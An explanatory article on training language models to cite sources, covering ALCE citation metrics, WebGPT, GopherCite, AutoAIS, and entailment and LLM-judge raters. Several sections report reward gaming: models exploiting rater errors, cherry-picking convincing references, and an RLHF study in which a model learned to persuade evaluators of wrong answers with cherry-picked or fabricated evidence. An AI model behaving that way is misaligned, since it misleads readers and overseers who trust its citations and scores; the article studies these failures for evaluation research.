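# Training language models to cite: automated attribution rewards and synthetic citation data

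## What a citation has to do, and how it is scored

Citation training teaches a language model to attach sources to what it writes. A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting a likely next fragment, and a false sentence can be as fluent as a true one. A citation lets the reader check the sentence against a source. Researchers call the link between a statement and the source offered as its evidence *attribution*. In the first systems, from 2021 and 2022, much of the training signal came from people who wrote and compared answers. Since 2023 it has come mostly from other models, which grade answers far more cheaply. It is still unclear how far readers can trust the citations of a model trained this way.

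### From question to cited answer

In the standard version of the task, a search program (the retriever) looks through a large collection of text for passages that seem relevant to a question. The language model then receives the question, the numbered passages, and an instruction to answer from the passages and cite them. It writes sentences that end in markers such as [1][3], which cite passages 1 and 3 as evidence.

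*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) set many of the details that later work adopted. Its benchmark, ALCE (Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation), splits its text collections into 100-word passages, partly because a person can check a short passage more easily than a whole web page, and partly because the models of 2023 could take in only a few pages at once. In the basic prompt, ChatGPT gets five passages and two worked examples, with instructions to cite one to three passages per sentence and no more than the sentence needs.

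Capable models can often cite correctly from a prompt alone. On one of ALCE's question sets, the cited passages fully supported 73.6% of the sentences in ChatGPT's answers. The figure was only 10.6% for LLaMA-13B, an open model without instruction training, which could copy facts from the passages but often cited the wrong one or none. When Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer from memory and then added the best-matching passage to each sentence as a citation, its figure fell to 26.7%.

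Commercial products had the same problem. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, hired 34 annotators to audit four search engines that write their own answers. Citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The answers that raters found more helpful tended to have less accurate citations, so readers could not judge the citations by how good an answer seemed.

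Models have improved enormously since then, but their citations have improved less than one might expect. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a web search tool and a set of research questions, then fetched the pages that their reports cited. For the frontier models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on topic, but a judge model found support for the specific claim in only 39% to 77% of cases. The test is fairly strict, since it counts "uncertain" as a failure and applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied three open-source "deep research" systems, in which several models search the web and write a long report together. Cited sources supported 58.7%, 28.5% and 7.1% of the sentences that needed a citation,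 and the system with the lowest figure was built on a small model.

Scores are higher on some other benchmarks. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes citation accuracy between 78% and 94% on one benchmark, but only 65% for the best system on another. The questions, judges and counting rules all differ, so these numbers are not a sound basis for ranking systems. Even at 94% accuracy, a report with fifty citations would contain about three bad ones, which the reader could not identify without checking the citations.

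Better instructions help a little. Hirsch and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt of the strongest of their three systems, forbidding it to use uncited information. The share of supported sentences rose from 64.5% to 69.6% on 50 questions, with standard errors of three to four points on each figure.

### Why nobody writes the training answers by hand

Supervised fine-tuning is the obvious way to teach a model to cite, but it requires several thousand good answers with citations for the model to imitate, and hardly anyone has them. Gao and colleagues released ALCE without training data because the question sets they drew on contain no cited answers. In *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on the same kinds of question, and they name the expense of collecting cited answers as one of the two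 main obstacles.

The costs of checking give some idea of that expense. Hirsch and colleagues paid graduate students $35 an hour to judge single sentences against the material behind them, and each judgement took about ten minutes, which comes to just under $6. At that rate, one check of every sentence in 3,000 four-sentence answers would cost about $70,000, before anyone had written the answers. (Their sentences came from long research reports with a great deal of source material. Five short passages would go faster.)

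Handwritten answers are also tied to the prompts they were written for, and a larger budget doesn't change that. A marker such as [3] means the third passage in one particular prompt. If the developers change the retriever, or just the order of its results, the markers point to the wrong text.

Automatic scoring avoids both problems because nobody has to write a reference answer. The model being trained writes its own answer from whatever passages it has, and a program grades the citations.

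### Recall, precision and F1

Liu and colleagues defined the basic measures for human graders. At almost the same time, Gao and colleagues built versions that a program can compute, and most training systems use these versions.

The program needs an *entailment model*, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model. This classifier, written φ(premise, hypothesis), takes two texts and outputs 1 if the premise supports the hypothesis and 0 if it doesn't. ALCE uses TRUE, a model with 11 billion parameters that, like any classifier, makes mistakes.

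Take a sentence *s* that cites a set of passages *C*.

*Citation recall* for the sentence is 1 if the sentence has at least one citation and φ(*C*, *s*) = 1, and 0 otherwise. To compute φ(*C*, *s*), the program joins all the passages in *C* into one premise. The recall of a whole answer is the average over its sentences.

*Citation precision* looks at each citation separately. A cited passage *c* is irrelevant if two things hold together:

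- *c* does not support the sentence alone: φ(*c*, *s*) = 0
- the other passages still support it without *c*: φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1

A citation scores 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the cited passage is not irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. An answer's precision is the average score of its citations.

*Citation F1* is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

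The F1 comes from Liu and colleagues. ALCE reports recall and precision separately, but later work such as *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) computes F1 on ALCE. F1 is a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so an answer scores poorly if it cites every passage for every sentence or if it has one correct citation and nine uncited sentences.

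Suppose a model writes "The firm was founded in 1998 in Oslo" and cites three passages. Passage A gives the year, passage B gives the city, and passage C names the chief executive. Together they support the sentence, so recall is 1. Neither A nor B supports the sentence alone, but both count toward precision because removing either would leave the year or the city unsupported. C is irrelevant because it can't support the sentence alone, and A and B support it without C. Precision is therefore 2/3, and F1 is (2 × 2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8.

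If the model adds "by two engineers" to the example sentence and no passage mentions any engineers, recall drops to 0, even if the passages support the rest of the sentence. Precision also drops to 0 for all three citations, because it requires a fully supported sentence.

Now suppose the original sentence cites passage D instead of C, and D gives the year, as A does. A is irrelevant because B and D support the sentence without it, and D is irrelevant because A and B do. Only B counts as relevant, so precision is 1/3, although a human reader would see nothing wrong with citing two sources for a date. Liu and colleagues' human graders would have accepted all three, because their rules give credit for partial support when the citations together support the sentence and none does so alone. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the flaw. They had no classifier that could recognise partial support, and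 ChatGPT did poorly when they tried it. Redundant citations don't lower precision when each passage supports the whole sentence. This is deliberate, because people often cite several sources for an important claim and some readers like it.

These measures assess whether the cited sources support a sentence, which is a weaker requirement than truth. Annotators in the search-engine audit judged whether a reader would accept the sentence if it began with "According to cited webpages", so a false sentence passes if it repeats an error from the cited webpage.

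A model can also score well without using the source it cites. When Huang and colleagues asked their trained model about spin in quantum mechanics, it described "spin up" and "spin down" states and cited two passages. None of the passages in the prompt mentioned spin states, so the model had evidently answered from its earlier training and added the citations afterwards. The metric can catch that case. But if one of the cited passages had happened to mention spin states, the citation could have received full marks even though the model still hadn't used the passage. Researchers therefore distinguish *citation correctness*, meaning that the source supports the statement, from *citation faithfulness*, meaning that the model relied on the source when it produced the statement. Recall and precision measure correctness.

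These definitions are still in use. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of the field, counts nine studies that reuse ALCE as a benchmark, and *Wyvern* (2026), a system that writes reports from text and images, scores them with essentially the same two formulas. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025), another survey, describes variants that replace the entailment model with a general language model prompted to act as judge, and variants that split each sentence into single claims before scoring. Some variants, including the one that Hirsch and colleagues use, first check whether a sentence needs a citation at all, whereas ALCE assumes that practically every sentence does. Two papers that both report a citation recall of 70% may therefore have measured different things.

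### ALCE's three question sets

ALCE takes 1,000 questions from each of three existing datasets. They ask for quite different answers, and the scores differ accordingly.

| Dataset | What it asks for | Text collection | How ALCE checks the content of the answer | ChatGPT's citation recall / precision (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | A factual question with several readings; the answer should cover them all | Wikipedia, 21 million passages | Share of the known short answers that appear word for word | 73.6 / 72.5 |
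| QAMPARI | A list of names or titles, gathered from different passages | Wikipedia, 21 million passages | Precision and recall of the list, with full recall for five correct items | 20.5 / 20.9 |
| ELI5 | An explanation in several sentences, for "why", "how" and "what" questions from a Reddit forum | Sphere, a filtered copy of the web, 899 million passages | Share of three claims, extracted from a human answer, that the response supports | 51.1 / 50.0 |

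In QAMPARI, each item in the answer list counts as a separate statement. For a question about which films Gong Li appeared in, a passage has to establish that she was in the film, and merely mentioning the title is not enough.

The check on content matters because it is easy to get a high citation score without answering the question well. Gao and colleagues tried copying the first two sentences of the top search result and citing that result. On ASQA, this gets a citation recall of 98.7%, but the copied text contains only 18.9% of the expected short answers, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT's answers.

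### Turning a score into a reward

Once a program can score an answer, developers can use the score as a *reward*, the number they want the model's answers to raise. They commonly do this in four ways.

Developers can use citation scores to filter training data. The model writes several answers to each training question, and the developers fine-tune it on the highest-scoring ones, which is called rejection sampling. They can also leave the model unchanged and, for each user question, generate N answers and return the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-N sampling. They can build preference pairs, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer to the same question, and train the model to make the better answer more likely relative to the worse. Or they can use reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps writing new answers and an algorithm adjusts it after each batch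 to make high-scoring answers more likely. Huang and colleagues used their rewards for both filtering and reinforcement learning, and *DR Tulu* (2025), a system for long research reports, includes a citation score in its reinforcement learning reward.

ALCE contains an early trial of best-of-N. Gao and colleagues drew four answers per question from ChatGPT, kept the one with the highest automatic citation recall, and had people grade a sample of the results. On ASQA, the sample's automatic recall rose from 75.3% to 83.9%, while recall as judged by people rose from 74.7% to 79.3%. On ELI5, automatic recall rose from 52.8% to 63.0% and human-judged recall from 50.8% to 59.7%. The human-judged gain on ASQA was therefore only about half the automatic one. The likely reason is that picking the highest of four scores favours answers that the classifier happens to overrate as well as well-cited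 ones, and the overrating raises only the automatic score.

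## WebGPT and GopherCite: rewards learned from human raters

The first rewards for cited answers came from people's judgments. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to search the web and quote from the pages it found. A few months later, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) did something similar with DeepMind's model Gopher and called the result GopherCite. Both teams paid people to compare answers, trained a second model to predict which answer people would prefer, and used its score as the reward.

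### WebGPT

WebGPT works in a text-only browser. At each step the model receives the question, the visible part of the current page and its past actions. It replies with one command, which can run a Bing search, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase on the page or quote an extract. The quote command stores the extract with the page's title and domain. The model browses until it chooses to stop or reaches a limit on the number of actions or the total length of the quotes. It then writes an answer from the question and the stored quotes, which it cites by number. WebGPT therefore chooses its own evidence, whereas a model in the ALCE benchmark gets a fixed set of passages.

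GPT-3 couldn't use the browser's commands without training, so contractors first used the browser to answer questions, nearly all from ELI5. This gave 6,209 demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning. The contractors also made 21,548 comparisons between pairs of mostly model-written answers. A demonstration took about 15 minutes and a comparison about 10, or roughly 5,100 hours of work in total.

In a full comparison, the rater judged how trustworthy the sources were, marked how well they supported each claim, rated the two answers on several points and then said which was more useful overall. Raters were supposed to give unsupported information the most weight in that last judgement. They did no research of their own, and counted a claim as supported if a reliable reference backed it or it was common knowledge. Two raters agreed on the better answer 73% of the time, compared with about 50%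 for guessing.

Only the final verdict went into training. The reward model took a question and an answer with its quotes, and produced a single number *r*. Nakano and colleagues trained it so that the difference between two scores gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being the one raters prefer, and a one-point lead raises that chance to about 73%. The researchers trained the reward model on about 16,000 of the comparisons and used the rest for evaluation. They also tried having it predict some of the raters' more detailed judgements, but this didn't significantly improve its accuracy. The reward therefore covered citation quality only as one part of overall usefulness.

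They then used the reward model for best-of-64 sampling and for reinforcement learning. With best-of-64 sampling, raters preferred the selected answer to a single attempt by the same model 68% of the time. Reinforcement learning did less well, at 58%, and adding it to best-of-N sampling helped little. Nakano and colleagues suggest this is partly because, with 64 attempts, the model can visit many more websites and the reward model can evaluate what it found afterwards. They add that reinforcement learning seemed more prone to exploit the reward model's mistakes, partly because few of the comparisons came from models trained that way.

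Raters preferred the best-of-64 answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. The researchers removed the citations for the Reddit comparison to make it fairer, so the 69% figure doesn't measure citation quality. In the comparison with demonstrators, raters judged whole answers, so the 56% figure doesn't measure how many of the individual claims had support.

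### GopherCite

GopherCite tested more directly whether a citation supports its claim. It passes the user's question to Google Search unchanged and reads long stretches of the resulting pages. Its output always consists of a claim, the title of a document and one quote from that document. While the model writes the quote, the software allows only text that occurs in the document, so the model can't invent one. The model can still choose a quote that doesn't support the claim, so human raters judged whether the quotes gave support.

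GopherCite's raters answered two questions about each response. An answer was *plausible* if it would be a reasonable, on-topic reply in a conversation. It was *supported* if the quote was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. Asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit with seeds there. Raters marked this answer as supported, because it came with a quote to that effect, but not plausible.

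Menick and colleagues also avoided the cost of handwritten demonstrations. They showed Gopher a few examples, had it generate tens of thousands of candidate answers, and asked contractors which were good. About 5,000 good examples made up the first training set. The reward model was trained on 33,242 rated pairs to predict which answer a rater would prefer and whether an answer was both supported and plausible. Like the raters, it was given only the quote chosen by the answering model, not the rest of the page.

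The main results are the percentages of answers that raters found both supported and plausible:

| Method | Natural Questions (short factual answers) | ELI5 (explanations) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, one answer | 50.4 | 36.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9 | 46.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, best of 64 | 80.0 | 57.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, best of N | 74.8 (N = 64) | 66.9 (N = 16) |
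| Human answer with human-chosen evidence | 83.5 | none available |

The margins of error are six to eight points, so it is uncertain which of the two best-of-N methods did better. Still, the reward model clearly helped, and picking from many candidates improved results more than reinforcement learning did when each was used alone. Menick and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning makes a model's answers more alike, which leaves less variety to choose from.

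GopherCite can also use the reward score to decide when not to answer, replying "I don't know" if its best candidate scores below a threshold. With the threshold set so that it attempted 70% of the questions, more than 90% of its answers on Natural Questions and more than 80% on ELI5 were supported and plausible. This is higher than the human figure in the table, but the human answers covered every question, including the hard ones.

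The test sets were small and filtered. Raters could skip questions, and to compare models fairly the researchers kept only the questions rated for every model, which left 115 of 307 on Natural Questions. Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Attributed Question Answering*, objected that the 80% is hard to interpret without knowing why raters skipped so many. If raters tended to skip difficult questions, the figure is too high.

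### Convenient sources and false answers

A rater who sees only the evidence the model selected can't know what it left out. Nakano and colleagues say that their procedure rewards a model for cherry-picking references that raters will find convincing. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT, which tended to accept a question's assumptions. Menick and colleagues give the example of an answer that cites one study when several others failed to replicate it. The quote is genuine and supports the claim, so the rater sees no sign of the problem. Both papers suggest debate as a possible remedy, with a second model looking for evidence against the claim.

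An answer can also be supported by its source and still be false. Both teams tested their systems on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. WebGPT did better than plain GPT-3, with 75% of its answers true and 54% both true and informative, but it sometimes relied on very poor sources, as when it answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

Raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers supported and plausible, but only 22.2% truthful and informative, about the same as Gopher without citations (21.2%). Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Such errors occur partly because GopherCite has to quote something. Few pages state that Red Bull doesn't give people wings, so the true answer is hard to support with a quote. Many negative and statistical claims have the same problem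 because no short passage can establish them.

More training against human approval could make this worse. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used rewards learned from human judgements to train a model to answer questions about a long text and argue for its answers. Its accuracy barely changed, but with one of the reward models, evaluators accepted its wrong answers 65.1% of the time, up from 41.0% before training. The evaluators had the text and three minutes per question. Some of the arguments that persuaded them used cherry-picked or fabricated evidence. Human raters who are short of time are therefore not a safe fallback whenever an automatic reward fails.

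### A standard question for raters

WebGPT's raters accepted common knowledge as support, while GopherCite's were told to mark an answer as unsupported if they happened to know it was false. Automating the raters' job first required a clear definition of support. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed a standard called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS) in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. Under its core test, a statement *s* is attributable to a source *P* if an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence "According to *P*, *s*".

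The test needs a statement that makes sense without its surroundings. "He was 25 years old" can't be checked until one knows who "he" is and when. AIS therefore evaluates the meaning of a sentence in context, for example "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". Raters work in two steps:

1. They see the text and any preceding conversation, without the source, and say whether they can understand all of the information in it.
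2. If they can, they see the source and say whether it fully supports all of that information.

Raters don't see the source at first, so they can't use it to fill gaps in an unclear answer. In the second step, a slightly changed detail or missing context is enough for a "no". On a strict reading, GopherCite's "wings" answer should fail because it omits that the source is reporting a slogan. By design, raters don't judge whether the source is true or trustworthy. This makes their task narrower and more repeatable, but it doesn't solve the problem of bad sources.

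Rashkin and colleagues tested the standard on conversational answers, news summaries and descriptions of tables. In one check, about 87% of the answers that raters could understand were attributable when the model could read the source document, against 22% to 25% when it couldn't. Pairs of trained annotators agreed on attribution in 88% to 92% of cases. On a small sample, annotators agreed less often with two of the researchers, who served as experts (86% on news summaries and 78% on one set of conversational answers). The experts tended to be stricter when the wording was vague. All the automatic measures described below are judged against human ratings, which also contain errors.

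### AutoAIS as a stand-in for people

The second AIS question is close to what an entailment model computes. *RARR* (2022), a system that finds sources for finished text and revises it, used such a model as an automatic version of the test, called AutoAIS. Bohnet and colleagues then checked how well AutoAIS matched human ratings. They simplified the task so that a system receives a question and returns a short answer with a pointer to one Wikipedia paragraph. For each system that people evaluated, five raters judged each of 1,000 answers, and the majority decided. AutoAIS judged answers with the classifier that ALCE later adopted, counting any score of at least 0.5 as support.

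Across systems, AutoAIS scores and human ratings had a Pearson correlation of 0.96 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). The older scoring method, which matches the answer against a reference answer, had a correlation of only 0.45 with the human ratings. For the best system, 66.3% of answers were attributable according to AutoAIS and 65.5% according to human raters. AutoAIS was less accurate for a model that had to recall the address of a Wikipedia page from memory, with a score of 41.5% compared with 46.0% from human raters. The human scores in the main experiments ranged from 26% to 65.5%, and a high correlation is easier to get when systems differ that much.

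The 0.96 correlation applies to the average scores of whole systems. On single answers, Bohnet and colleagues found the correlation much lower and more variable, and they advised against reading much into individual scores. A classifier that wrongly accepts 15 of 100 answers and wrongly rejects 15 others gets the average exactly right but misjudges 30 answers. That is fine for comparing two systems, but a reward has to grade single answers. Later work sometimes omits this qualification. *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025), for example, describes AutoAIS as highly correlated with human annotation, though the paper relies on human labels for its own evaluation.

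Bohnet and colleagues also let AutoAIS choose the best of 50 retrieved passages, which is already a form of optimization against the classifier. This raised the human-rated score of the best system from 65.5% to 71.4%, and that of the best system that looked up its evidence after answering from 55.6% to 59.0%. But people rated these versions lower than their AutoAIS scores would have predicted, much as in ALCE's later best-of-four trial. *RARR* had reported that AutoAIS had a correlation of 0.74 with human ratings and tended to accept unsupported sentences. In a reward, this error is more dangerous than rejecting supported sentences, because training can teach a model to produce more of the unsupported sentences that the classifier accepts.

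Bohnet and colleagues nevertheless suggested that AutoAIS could serve as a training signal, though a noisy one. Huang and colleagues later trained a model using an entailment model's outputs, and they included a comparison run in which each answer received a single score. This run used the same general reinforcement learning design as WebGPT and GopherCite, but the score did not come from a model of human preferences.

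## Entailment models and LLM judges as automatic raters

Every automatic citation reward needs a rater, a model that decides whether a source supports a sentence. Developers mostly use an entailment model or a general language model with a grading prompt. A rater's usefulness for a reward depends on how well it judges single sentences.

### How an entailment model scores a citation

The classifier in ALCE and AutoAIS comes from *TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022), a comparison of fact-checking methods. *TRUE* fine-tuned T5-11B, a general text model, on Adversarial NLI, a dataset with many examples that earlier entailment models got wrong. The classifier takes the cited passage as premise and the sentence as hypothesis, and returns a probability that the passage supports the sentence. A program then counts the sentence as supported if the probability is above a threshold, often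 0.5. A higher threshold accepts fewer unsupported sentences but also rejects more supported ones.

Honovich and colleagues tested how well 12 methods judge single texts, using 11 datasets with about 105,000 texts that people had labelled as consistent or inconsistent with a source. They measured AUC, the percentage chance that a randomly chosen consistent text scores higher than a randomly chosen inconsistent one, so guessing gets 50. T5-11B averaged 81.5 on nine of the datasets, with scores from 72.7 to 89.4. A smaller version averaged 76.8.

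A yes-or-no reward needs a threshold, but AUC doesn't indicate where to set it. *Schroedinger's Threshold* (2024) is about how a method can have a good AUC and still be inaccurate once somebody fixes the threshold.

Automatic raters have trouble catching small errors in mostly correct sentences. One source stated that "philately" is the English version of a French word coined by Georges Herpin. A model turned this into the claim that "philately" is itself a French word, and the three best methods in the study all accepted it. These methods also scored lower when the source was longer than about 200 words. ALCE's passages are 100 words each, so joining three of them into one premise exceeds that length.

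### LLM judges and small checkers

An LLM judge gets the same two texts plus written instructions, and returns a label or a score. It can easily be asked for more than a yes or no, such as a choice between full, partial and no support, which a program can convert into 1, 0.5 and 0. Partial credit would help with the redundant-citation problem in ALCE's precision measure. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used different labels, which separate a source that lacks the necessary information from one that contradicts the claim. A developer might want to penalise contradictions more heavily.

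LLM judges are now common in reinforcement learning. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write research reports, using Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to judge whether each report met a list of criteria. The judge's scores made up half of the reward. Citation quality, measured claim by claim, made up a fifth, and the rest came from formatting and sufficient use of search.

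Reinforcement learning requires checking thousands of answers, and each answer can take many model calls. According to *MiniCheck* (2024), a biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 separate facts, and checking each against five documents takes 130 to 205 calls. The paper therefore introduces a checker with only 770 million parameters, which it reports is as accurate as GPT-4 at one four-hundredth of the cost.

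MiniCheck is trained on synthetic examples that require combining several sentences. GPT-3.5 splits a claim into single facts, and GPT-4 writes two sentences for each fact that support it only when read together. For the fact that a bridge opened in 1932, one sentence might state that work began in 1924 and the other that it took eight years. GPT-4 then writes a document containing all the sentences, which supports the claim, and other versions that each omit one sentence, which usually don't. A second procedure removes sentences from human-written documents. The training set combines about 14,000 examples from these two procedures with 21,000 from Adversarial NLI. On a benchmark of ten human-labelled datasets, MiniCheck beat earlier specialised checkers by 4 to 10 percentage points.

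MiniCheck assumes that a single document can support the whole claim, so it checks the documents one by one and accepts the claim if any of them supports it. A sentence that takes a year from one passage and a city from another would fail, unless the developer joins the passages first. MiniCheck reports no need to join passages in its datasets, but cited sentences commonly draw on more than one.

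### How often the raters agree with people

Yue and colleagues ran one of the first direct tests of LLM judges. They wrote questions in 12 subject areas, put them to Microsoft's New Bing search engine, and labelled 242 pairs of answer and source by hand. GPT-4 chose the correct label out of three about 85% of the time, and ChatGPT 55%. GPT-4 was weakest at identifying contradictions, with an F1 score of only 45% for that label, against nearly 90% for the other two. The researchers also made a larger set of about 4,000 examples by altering existing questions and sources, and GPT-4 got 56% right on a sample of 500. Faulty labels explain part of the gap between the two results, since only 84% of the artificial examples that the researchers inspected were labelled correctly.

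GPT-4 made roughly three dozen errors on the New Bing set. In 31% of them it missed a detail such as a number or a date, and in 22% it misunderstood the labels. Another 14% involved operations such as comparing quantities. In one case GPT-4 accepted an average salary of $131,930 when the source gave $132,147, on the grounds that the two were very close.

A year later, *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) combined seven datasets into two test sets with 3,296 claims in total, half supported and half unsupported, so we can calculate the two error rates separately. The table gives them for the TRUE classifier and for GPT-4 instructed to reason before answering.

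| Dataset | TRUE: unsupported claims accepted | TRUE: supported claims rejected | GPT-4: unsupported claims accepted | GPT-4: supported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertQA (questions from specialists) | 36% | 55% | 53% | 28% |
| Stanford-GenSearch (the 2023 search-engine audit) | 32% | 31% | 39% | 17% |
| AttributedQA (short factual answers) | 16% | 14% | 20% | 16% |
| LFQA (long explanations) | 2% | 36% | 30% | 10% |
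| BEGIN (conversation) | 10% | 17% | 37% | 7% |
| AttrEval-GenSearch (the New Bing set) | 5% | 41% | 16% | 17% |
| HAGRID (answers from retrieved passages) | 29% | 14% | 37% | 10% |

GPT-4 accepted more unsupported claims than TRUE on all seven datasets, so it is the riskier reward, even though the two had similar overall accuracy. Newer judges are presumably better, but an error rate measured on one task may not carry over to a different one. TRUE wrongly accepted 2% of unsupported claims on one dataset and 36% on another.

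Li and colleagues told GPT-3.5, which they used as a judge, to be stricter and check every detail. This mostly replaced wrong acceptances with wrong rejections. Training on about 13,000 labelled examples helped more, raising the average score across models by 9 points on datasets from the training mix and by 4.6 points on the others.

They also examined 321 of GPT-3.5's errors. About two thirds came from missing or misreading details. In one, the source described a party leader who "fell out of favor with the regime", and the model accepted the claim that he had become a traitor. Another 27% arose because the annotators and the model had seen different text. The annotators had often read the whole web page, while the model got only an extract, so some of these "errors" were reasonable judgements of the extract.

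Human labels contain errors in other datasets too. Honovich and colleagues found wrong labels in 10 of 100 randomly chosen examples. They also inspected 80 examples where their three best methods all disagreed with the label, and found that the label was wrong in 35. A rater that matched every human label in such data would therefore be wrong on some examples.

The best rater seems to depend on the task. *Attribute or Abstain* (2024) compared TRUE, MiniCheck and a model from Yue and colleagues' project on hand-labelled samples from three datasets. MiniCheck did best on questions about scientific papers, and TRUE did best on Wikipedia questions and on summaries of government reports.

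*CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) used a broader test. Annotators saw all the passages that the answering model had received, including those it didn't cite. They first marked the 13% of statements that needed no citation, such as a restatement of the question or a conclusion from earlier sentences. For the rest, they listed the citations they would add or delete, then rated the existing ones from 1 to 5. A citation could lose points if a better source was available, such as a physics textbook instead of a film script.

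On 1,000 answers, the TRUE-based recall score correlated at only 0.41 with the annotators' ratings of single statements. A GPT-4o judge that allows partial support reached 0.61, and Xu and colleagues' own method, in which GPT-4o follows the same steps as the annotators, reached 0.73. TRUE scored low partly because it was never meant to assess whether a better source was available. Xu and colleagues' method also had an advantage because they developed it on 200 answers from the same batch of annotations. But if the annotators' ratings are close to what readers want from citations, a reward based on entailment alone leaves out much of it.

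### When the rater becomes the reward

Suppose a rater accepts 90% of supported sentences and 20% of unsupported ones, and its mistakes are random. With one point for each accepted sentence, a supported sentence earns 0.9 points on average and an unsupported one earns 0.2. The difference is 0.7 points, compared with 1 for a perfect rater, so training still pushes the model toward supported sentences, but with a weaker and noisier signal.

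Automatic raters make systematic errors. An entailment model, for example, always gives the same output for the same input, and its mistakes concentrate on certain kinds of sentence, such as those with a slightly wrong number or a claim somewhat stronger than the source. If the model being trained can produce a kind of sentence that the rater wrongly accepts, the reward will teach it to do so.

Take 100 sentences, of which 60 are truly supported. The rater accepts 54 of these (90%) and 8 of the other 40 (20%). Of the 62 sentences it accepts, 54 are truly supported, or 87%. In general, if *p* is the share of supported sentences, *a* the rate at which the rater accepts them, and *b* the rate at which it accepts the rest:

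share of accepted sentences that are truly supported = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

Now suppose the 8 wrongly accepted sentences all belong to one kind that the rater always accepts, and training produces more of them.

| | Truly supported | Unsupported but accepted | Rater's score | Truly supported among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 8 of 40 | 62% | 87% |
| More of the accepted kind | 60 | 20 of 40 | 74% | 73% |
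| All unsupported sentences are of this kind | 60 | 40 of 40 | 94% | 57% |
| They also replace supported sentences | 40 | 60 of 60 | 96% | 38% |

The result in the last row can occur because the rater accepts every unsupported sentence of this kind but only 90% of supported sentences, so the reward favours the unsupported ones.

The score rises in every row, although true support never does. In the second row, the score goes from 62% to 74%. If the rater's error rates had stayed the same, that would mean true support had risen from 60% to 77%. A developer who sees only the score can't tell whether true support rose or the error rates changed.

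The two effects probably occur together in practice, as in ALCE's best-of-four trial, where human-judged recall rose less than automatic recall. Reinforcement learning gives a model far more opportunity to learn what the rater overrates than choosing among four answers does.

### Training and testing with the same rater

If the final test uses the same rater as the training, it repeats the rater's errors and counts mistakes the model learned from them as progress. Huang and colleagues used ALCE's scoring functions, which include the TRUE classifier, as both rewards and test measures. If the model had learned to write a kind of sentence that TRUE overrates on any question, their use of new test questions would not have revealed it.

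They also tested on ExpertQA, which wasn't in the training data. The share of sentences that AutoAIS counted as supported rose from 51.3% to 66.1% over the course of training. FActScore, which estimates how many claims are true and played no part in the reward, barely changed (83.5% to 83.8%). This isn't a contradiction, since citations can improve without the claims becoming truer. But AutoAIS usually runs on TRUE as well, so it is hardly an independent check. In Li and colleagues' sample from ExpertQA, TRUE accepted 45% of the supported claims and 36% of the unsupported ones, which is not much better than chance. (The sources there were extracts chosen by annotators, so the rates may not apply exactly.)

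Huang and colleagues read 30 of the trained model's answers themselves. They found that 63% of the citation errors were misreadings of the cited passages, mostly of a single passage. Raters tend to miss these errors, which may explain their large share, but they may also be the hardest to train away. We can't tell which without a similar count from before training.

One remedy is to test with a different rater, which can reverse the ranking. LongCite, a pair of models fine-tuned to cite passages in long documents, outscored commercial models when its developers used GPT-4o as the judge. Under Xu and colleagues' method, the better LongCite model scored 0.56 and GPT-4o scored 0.90. Xu and colleagues suspect that the earlier judge inflated the scores of long answers by giving full marks to every statement that needs no citation. When they counted only sentences with citations, the gap narrowed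 to 0.84 against 0.95. They tested on short retrieved passages, not the long documents LongCite was built for, so their results don't settle which ranking is right, but they do mean that the original ranking depended on the judge.

A second rater only catches the first rater's mistakes if it doesn't make the same ones. Entailment models and LLM judges both miss fine details, so a slightly wrong number could get past both. Related models may share even more mistakes. Yue and colleagues warn that their 85% figure for GPT-4 could be too high because New Bing, which wrote the answers, also ran on GPT-4.

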